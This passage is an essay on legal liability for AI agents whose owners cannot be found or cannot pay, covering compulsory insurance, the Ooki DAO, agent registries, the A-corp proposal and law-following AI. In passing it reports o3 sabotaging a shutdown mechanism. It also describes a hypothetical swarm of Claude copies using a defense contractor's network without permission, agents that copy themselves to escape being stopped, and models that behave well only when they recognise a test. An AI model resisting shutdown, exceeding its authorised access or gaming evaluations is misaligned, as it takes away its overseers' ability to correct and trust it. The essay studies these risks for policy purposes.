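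Compulsory insurance is more promising for such operators. In the hospital example, a fair premium would be $100,000 without the precaution and $10,000 with it, so an operator who had to insure would spend $20,000 on the precaution to get the lower premium. Few would buy full cover voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would pay for harm that the operator could otherwise leave victims to bear.

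But the insurer must be able to see whether the operator took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and an insured operator has even less reason to be careful than one who could lose $500,000. An insurer could check whether an agent has a spending limit or needs approval to publish. It would have more trouble discovering that the operator answers every question with "you respond".

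The state could instead require operators to own enough to pay for any harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this rule may exclude people who should be able to take part. In the example, a careful operator would need $10 million to run an agent whose expected harm is $10,000.

### Hit-and-run drivers, taxi companies and the Ooki DAO

Motoring law has long dealt with defendants who are poor, missing or both. License plates make cars traceable, nearly every American state requires insurance, and fleeing an accident is a crime. About one in seven American drivers is still uninsured, so some states require people to carry insurance against uninsured drivers, and some have set up public funds for victims. This extra insurance and the public funds compensate victims, but they do not make drivers who cannot be traced more careful.

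Owners can also hide behind companies with almost no assets. In 1966, New York's highest court heard a case against a taxi owner who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A man run over by one of the cabs wanted the owner to pay personally. The court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay.

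According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank thinks the problem would be worse if AI systems became legal persons, because an owner could split a business into a great many such entities at almost no cost. A capital requirement for each entity would then be ineffective. Zucca would add up the liability of all the entities under common control, which would also have worked against the taxi owner.

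The Ooki DAO came closest to having no owner. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members, usually holders of digital tokens, vote on how to run a piece of software. In 2021, the founders of a cryptocurrency trading service transferred control of it to the DAO, which had no officers and no address. One founder had said that the transfer would leave them unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

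The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO in September 2022 and delivered the papers through its website's help chat and online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted that the agency could sue the DAO as an association, but also had the agency serve the two founders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and close its website, and the order extended to companies that hosted the site.

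This case supports the continuity reply, since a court reached a defendant designed to be out of reach. But the judge wanted the papers served on people he could name, and he relied on other companies to carry out the order. The companies that hosted the site could take it down, but they could not delete programs from a blockchain, because thousands of computers keep copies of it.

Intermediaries like these are often the only parties a court can find, and countries differ in how much they require of them. In England, a website can lose one of its main defenses to a defamation claim if the victim can't identify who wrote a post and the site ignores a proper complaint. A similar rule would have given Shambaugh some leverage over GitHub, but it also gives websites a reason to remove true statements whenever someone complains.

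### Rajagopalan's missing human

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thinks debates about legal personhood for AI overlook the people who make legal personhood work. The abstract of Rajagopalan's paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Examples include Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. A Hindu deity can own a temple's land, for instance, but a human manager looks after it.

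Giving legal status to something that can act only through humans becomes awkward when the humans' role is unclear. In 2017, an Indian high court declared the Ganges a legal person and named officials to act for it. The state government asked the Supreme Court who would have to pay if the river flooded and people drowned, and the Court suspended the ruling. By contrast, an AI agent can act by itself but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human answers for it.

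Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups by who developed and deployed them. In the first, one firm did both, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known, as when an airline runs a chatbot on another company's model. In the third, neither can be identified. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, makes a similar distinction and accepts corporate liability for OpenAI, but not as a solution for agents with no owner.

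The paper tests five legal doctrines on each kind of deployment. All five fail for ownerless agents because of what each doctrine requires.

| Doctrine | Whom the victim has to find |
|---|---|
| Agency law | A principal for whom the agent was acting |
| Products liability | A business that made or sold a defective product |
| Enterprise liability | A business whose activity created the risk |
| Negligence | Someone who owed the victim care and did not take it |
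| Strict liability | Someone who kept or did the dangerous thing |

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but still has to find a defendant. Agency law may not apply even when the developer and user are known. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) welcomes Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is only an instrument, not the legal agent of its developer or user.

Making the agent a legal person would not help by itself either. Rajagopalan says personhood would supply a name to put at the top of a lawsuit (the "caption"), but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

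The argument is convincing, but "no identifiable" owner covers a wide range of cases. Shambaugh's attacker had an operator who had a GitHub account and presumably paid for at least some of the models. A determined prosecutor with subpoenas could probably have found that person, but a volunteer with a damaged reputation could not justify the expense. In many cases the owner is unidentified mainly because searching is too expensive, and a good register would make it cheaper.

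### A register for agents

Rajagopalan's remedy borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. It has six layers, most of which have familiar counterparts:

1. Registration records who answers for the agent, as an aircraft register does for planes.
2. Identification makes the agent present its registered identifier whenever it acts, much as most drones in the United States must broadcast theirs.
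3. Verification lets others check that the identifier is genuine.
4. Financial responsibility means that someone has shown they can pay for the harm the agent might do. American trucking companies generally need at least $750,000 of cover to carry ordinary freight between states.
5. Lifecycle traceability keeps the record attached to the agent as it changes.
6. Suspension gives someone the power to stop it.

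Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also want agents to carry IDs traceable to a responsible party, and would limit agents' access to finance. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity that would tie each action to a human owner. Existing law requires much less. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European Union's registration requirement covers only a narrow class of high-risk systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, which does little for a victim who has nobody to sue.

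Someone who means harm has no wish to register an agent. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes attracting operators with legal protections and requiring a bond only at the highest of three tiers. Rajagopalan relies more on exclusion, borrowing from the law of the sea, under which a ship without a nationality loses much of its protection from interference. Under Rajagopalan's proposal, an unregistered agent would be "presumptively unlawful" (quoted in Pearson and Cowen, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*), and any company that follows the rules could refuse to serve it. The agent might still operate, but it would have trouble renting a server or opening a bank account.

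The obvious way around this is for an agent to pose as a human. To turn away unregistered agents, a website has to identify them, and the surest way is to make all users prove who they are. This would end a good deal of anonymous speech by people, including whistleblowers, to catch a few programs. Requiring identification might be reasonable for bank accounts, where customers already have to provide it, but it seems excessive for posting on a blog.

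### Copies, open weights and neglect

The law's experience with cars and shell companies helps with much of this, but AI agents add some difficulties. The most serious comes from open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. OpenAI could cut off access to an experimental model it decided was too dangerous, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already saved. Pearson points out that checks on rented computing power would miss anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware, and would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

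One could make the developer pay, since it may be the only party with a known address. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for developers. The case for making developers pay is good when they release weights they know are dangerous. It is weaker when strangers have since retrained the model or merged it with another, and nobody can tell whose work caused the harm. A developer that expected to pay for harm from every later use would probably stop publishing weights, and many harmless users would lose access to them.

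An agent is also harder to remove from use than a hit-and-run driver's car because it can be copied. Anyone with Rathbun's text files could start it again under another name. Pearson mentions platforms where people can already create agents that have no activity logs or off switch and that copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

An agent can also keep running after its operator has lost interest, disappeared or died. In this way it resembles an abandoned oil well, which can leak for decades after its owner goes bankrupt. American regulators make drillers post a bond to pay for plugging their wells. On federal land, the minimum bond for a lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, which was often far too little. In 2021, Congress set aside $4.7 billion to clean up wells that nobody else would pay for.

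Unlike a leaking well, a neglected agent can move on to disturb new people. A register could deal with ordinary neglect by requiring a person to renew each agent's registration every month, with hosting companies cutting off any agent whose registration lapsed. This would not reach an agent running open weights on a forgotten home computer, which could continue until somebody noticed the electricity it used.

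## The A-corp proposal: giving AI agents something to lose

A register like Rajagopalan's would let a victim find out which person is responsible for an agent, but it would give the agent no new reason to behave well. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving agents property that a court can take away. A court would first have to know which agent acted, which is harder to establish for AI than for people.

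### Seventeen Claudes and a defense contractor

The proposal's example is set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude fix a slow internet connection, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself. The group consults a GPT service, hands some of the work to cheap open-source Qwen agents, and exchanges data with a network-mapping company's AIs. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An agent that called itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

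Arbel and colleagues divide the question "who did this?" into two. Thin identity concerns which human stands behind an act, while thick identity concerns which lasting unit has the goals that a sanction could affect. If all 17 copies want the same result and don't mind which of them achieves it, they are in effect one agent, but if each cares only about its own task, they are 17 agents.

They illustrate the difference with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law would have to treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one.

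### Whether suing humans is enough

*How to Count AIs* quotes Balkin for the opposing view that law mainly has to decide "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" after a robot injures someone. Balkin's later proposal with Ayres rests on the same idea and needs only thin identity.

Arbel and colleagues answer by comparing the user of an AI agent to an employer. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company can screen and supervise its staff, but it usually can't know that one of them is planning a murder. The employee does know, and can easily prevent the murder by not committing it. Similarly, even a careful user can't foresee every decision an AI agent will make, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

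The agent is sometimes best placed to prevent the harm, as the analogy suggests, but the analogy understates what humans can do. Wal-Mart can't retrain an employee's brain or run a thousand copies of him through a test, whereas a developer can do both with a model. Liability can also be useful when nobody could have prevented the particular act, because an owner who has to pay for every harm may give the agent fewer permissions, buy insurance or decide not to use it. So Balkin's view is strong as long as a court can find a human who can pay, but much weaker when the human is missing, poor or beyond the court's reach.

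### How an A-corp would work

The proposed remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would record its owners.

When someone sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives a secret digital key. The key produces a signature that others can check but cannot forge, and an act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries that signature. The manager can also issue narrower permissions to subordinate AIs. In the home network example, one copy of Claude might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or website could check a permission in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. If a subordinate AI misuses its permission, the A-corp can't argue that the AI exceeded its authority,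 because the law doesn't recognize the subordinate.

This would solve the problem of thin identity, since each signature can be traced to an A-corp and each A-corp to an owner. The argument about thick identity is more ambitious.

1. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs resources to pursue them, above all computing power. The A-corp is where it would hold them.

2. A manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals would soon see the money spent on those goals. It will therefore share control only with AIs it trusts. A Claude that is trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let a Claude that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but not buy tickets.

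3. Some managers will trust the wrong AIs. Their A-corps will waste their money and fail, so the surviving A-corps will be those whose AIs mostly work toward the same ends.

4. Damages would leave such an A-corp with less to spend on its goals, so it will take care to avoid them.

Nobody outside the A-corp would need to know how many AIs it contains or what their goals are. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, partly because some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand. They would eventually require agents that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to verify them.

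### What the argument assumes

Much of this is prediction. The table lists what the argument needs and how well the evidence supports it.

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify who authorized an act | Good, since websites and payment systems already do this |
| Agents' goals are stable enough for costs to affect their behavior | Partial, since agents work around obstacles but can also change course when someone rewords a request |
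| Agents respond to legal penalties | Weak, resting on an online simulation that readers can try, with no reported results |
| Agents can get resources only through an A-corp | Depends on a law that does not exist |
| Managers can tell which other AIs share their goals | Prediction, with some research suggesting that models can report parts of their own internal states |
| Managers will guard their keys | Prediction without evidence |
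| Competition will leave A-corps with coherent goals | Prediction without evidence, by analogy with companies |
| The survivors will take care to avoid damages | Prediction without evidence for AIs, and the evidence for companies is mixed |
| Owners will leave enough money in the A-corp | Prediction without evidence |

One weakness of the prediction about competition is that competition eliminates A-corps that lose money, whether or not they break the law. Volkswagen sold rigged cars for about six years before anyone outside the company caught it, and it survived the penalties. An A-corp that cheats only where detection is unlikely could have coherent goals and drive its honest competitors out of business.

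### Fining an agent that can copy itself

Suppose an A-corp owns $50,000, and its manager can save $2,000 by skipping a safety check. Skipping it creates a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If courts trace every such harm to the A-corp, its expected loss from skipping the check is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, so the manager does the check. But if the manager first moves $40,000 into a second A-corp, the expected loss falls to $500. The manager will then skip the check, even though this causes $50,000 of expected harm.

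This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, and an owner can create it simply by withdrawing the profits every week. A-corp owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had left in the A-corp but not their homes. A user whom a court would otherwise hold fully liable would therefore have less to lose. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability as a way to attract owners. They point out that courts can still hold an owner liable for underfunding an A-corp or ordering it to do wrong, and they are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. The New York taxi case suggests that courts can be slow to hold owners liable for underfunded companies.

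Copying makes the problem worse. Two copies of a model might run separate A-corps for different owners and not care which of them succeeds. As with the second pair of twins, one could then take the risks while the other kept the money. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges this limit, saying the proposal works "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". It responds to the worry that AIs will set up countless A-corps by arguing that each would cost money to register and fund, and that splitting up would make an A-corp harder to run. A legislature could raise that cost, but doing so would also keep out careful people with little money.

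A fine may also fail to deter an agent that won't need money by the time a court imposes it. If an agent's only goal is to book a flight by Friday, losing everything in its account next year won't affect that goal. OpenAI's agents in July were in much the same position, since they were trying to pass a test that would have ended long before any judgment.

There is a little evidence that some models act as if their survival matters. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 experiments, on models that are now old, by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, as if a surviving copy would count. But o3 resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine"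 instead of "yourself". If such a small change in wording can change how much survival matters to models, a legislature would have trouble choosing a fine that deters them.

Fines seem most promising for an A-corp with a long-running business and ample money, such as one that manages a warehouse and must restock every month. They are least useful against a short-lived agent or a harm so large that no A-corp could pay for it. Arbel and colleagues promise to address both criminals who switch identities and one-time catastrophes, but their replies to objections hardly discuss either.

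Taking an agent's money can help even if the threat of losing it doesn't deter the agent, because an agent that can't pay for computing power can't run. Arbel and colleagues compare a copied model without resources to DNA in a test tube. Taking the money would stop an agent that rents its computers from law-abiding companies, but not one that runs on stolen machines or its operator's own hardware.

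### Feelings, deception and power

One objection to the A-corp is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AIs may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behavior. This seems right but incomplete. A chess program will give up a pawn to save its queen without feeling fear, but it protects the queen because losing it makes losing the game more likely. Arbel and colleagues still have to show that a fine would be connected to an agent's goals in the same way.

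Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that owning property would help it gain that power. The reply is that an A-corp's wealth is on the record, so a court can seize it, and that an AI that can prosper legally has less to gain from rebellion. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would also help to stop one that turned on everyone else, and the tools A-corps develop to monitor their own AIs could be used to monitor the A-corps themselves.

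The first of these points is the best, as long as the state remains stronger than the A-corp. The point about prospering legally is doubtful because the money belongs to the owner. *How to Count AIs* concedes in a note that an owner whose AI had different goals might withdraw everything and close the A-corp, though it adds that an owner might instead pay a successful AI a kind of salary. If most A-corps run on a few similar models, other A-corps may not be reliable defenders, since they could go wrong at the same time.

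The last objection is that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it has earned trust. These are reasonable policies, but governments can tax AI profits without creating A-corps. They also assume that politics would stay independent of the new wealth, although, as Kolt points out, corporations can influence the laws that govern them.

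The law professor Lynn LoPucki reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), which argues for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki worried that these businesses would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think the United States could limit this by controlling access to its markets and computing power.

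### Taking personhood apart

The A-corp gives AIs a fixed set of legal powers, but a legislature could choose a different set. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, in which a villager might be entitled to farm a plot but not to sell it. An AI could likewise make contracts and be required to pay damages without having the right to vote, and no one would have to decide whether it is conscious.

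Leibo and colleagues' main precedent for holding a thing responsible is the law of the sea. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow victims to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues want something similar for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. They think requiring a human sponsor for every agent would not be enough, because sponsors die, hide or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did.

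A ship is a good defendant because it is valuable and there is only one of it. People are also hard to duplicate, and they can't easily change their fingerprints or families to escape a penalty. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and point out that AI agents lack it. A penalized agent could copy itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest business owner closes an indebted company and opens another.

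The A-corp proposal would recreate the friction artificially. An agent would have to register to do business, and it might have to put up money that it would forfeit for misconduct. The registry could record which agent created which, and companies that run AI models could refuse to serve an agent without valid credentials. In one version, only the agent that did wrong would lose its registration. In another, the agents that supervised it, worked with it or came from the same creator would also face consequences, such as closer monitoring.

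The collective version deals better with copies. A copy of a fraudulent agent probably has the same dispositions, so monitoring it is a sensible precaution, whereas punishing a thief's brother is unjust because the brother has a mind of his own.

The main gap in the plan is that Leibo and colleagues assume the companies supplying the underlying models are already accountable. They expect these companies to act as gatekeepers, but an agent running on open weights would not have to go through them.

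### Building the law into the agent

An A-corp's manager would obey the law when the penalty for breaking it is too high, much like Holmes's bad man. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would be profitable. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that will commit a crime for its owner if it expects to get away with it.

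O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties without giving them rights, and require the people who build or use agents in high-stakes settings to make sure the agents comply. They base this on ordinary employment, where a human agent has no duty to carry out an illegal order. Nobody would have to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read and reason about them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, but they care most about core areas such as criminal and constitutional law.

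They suggest that the law could often apply to AI agents without the guilty mind that many crimes require. For example, an agent would comply with a law against obtaining property by deception if it never made false statements to get someone's property, whatever it knew or intended.

The case for this approach is strongest in government, where lawsuits often don't work. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and this permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same thing in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the federal civil rights statute applies only to a "person". Making the AI warden an A-corp would give the prisoner a defendant, but taxpayers would have to fund it, so it is unclear why losing the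 money would matter to the AI. An agent that refused to forge the note would be much better.

Balkin has an objection to this as well. He argued that people who criticize an algorithm are really criticizing those who made and used it, or "the Rabbi, not the Golem", after the legend of a rabbi who brings a clay servant to life. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that the stabber is to blame, not the knife. But they think that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. The two sides may be closer in practice than they seem. A knife can't pay a fine, so the law would have to enforce the requirement against whoever made or sold knives that failed to retract. Balkin could accept that as another duty for humans. The agent's own duty would still be useful as a standard for judging whether the humans had met theirs.

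Unlike a fine, a built-in refusal to follow illegal orders could work on an agent that has no money, no future and a million copies. O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof of that refusal before an agent takes on certain government work, but a model that recognizes tests might refuse every illegal order during testing and still obey one when working in the prison. A government can investigate further than most because it is the customer. It could refuse to buy an agent unless its own auditors got the weights and training data, as the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment did.
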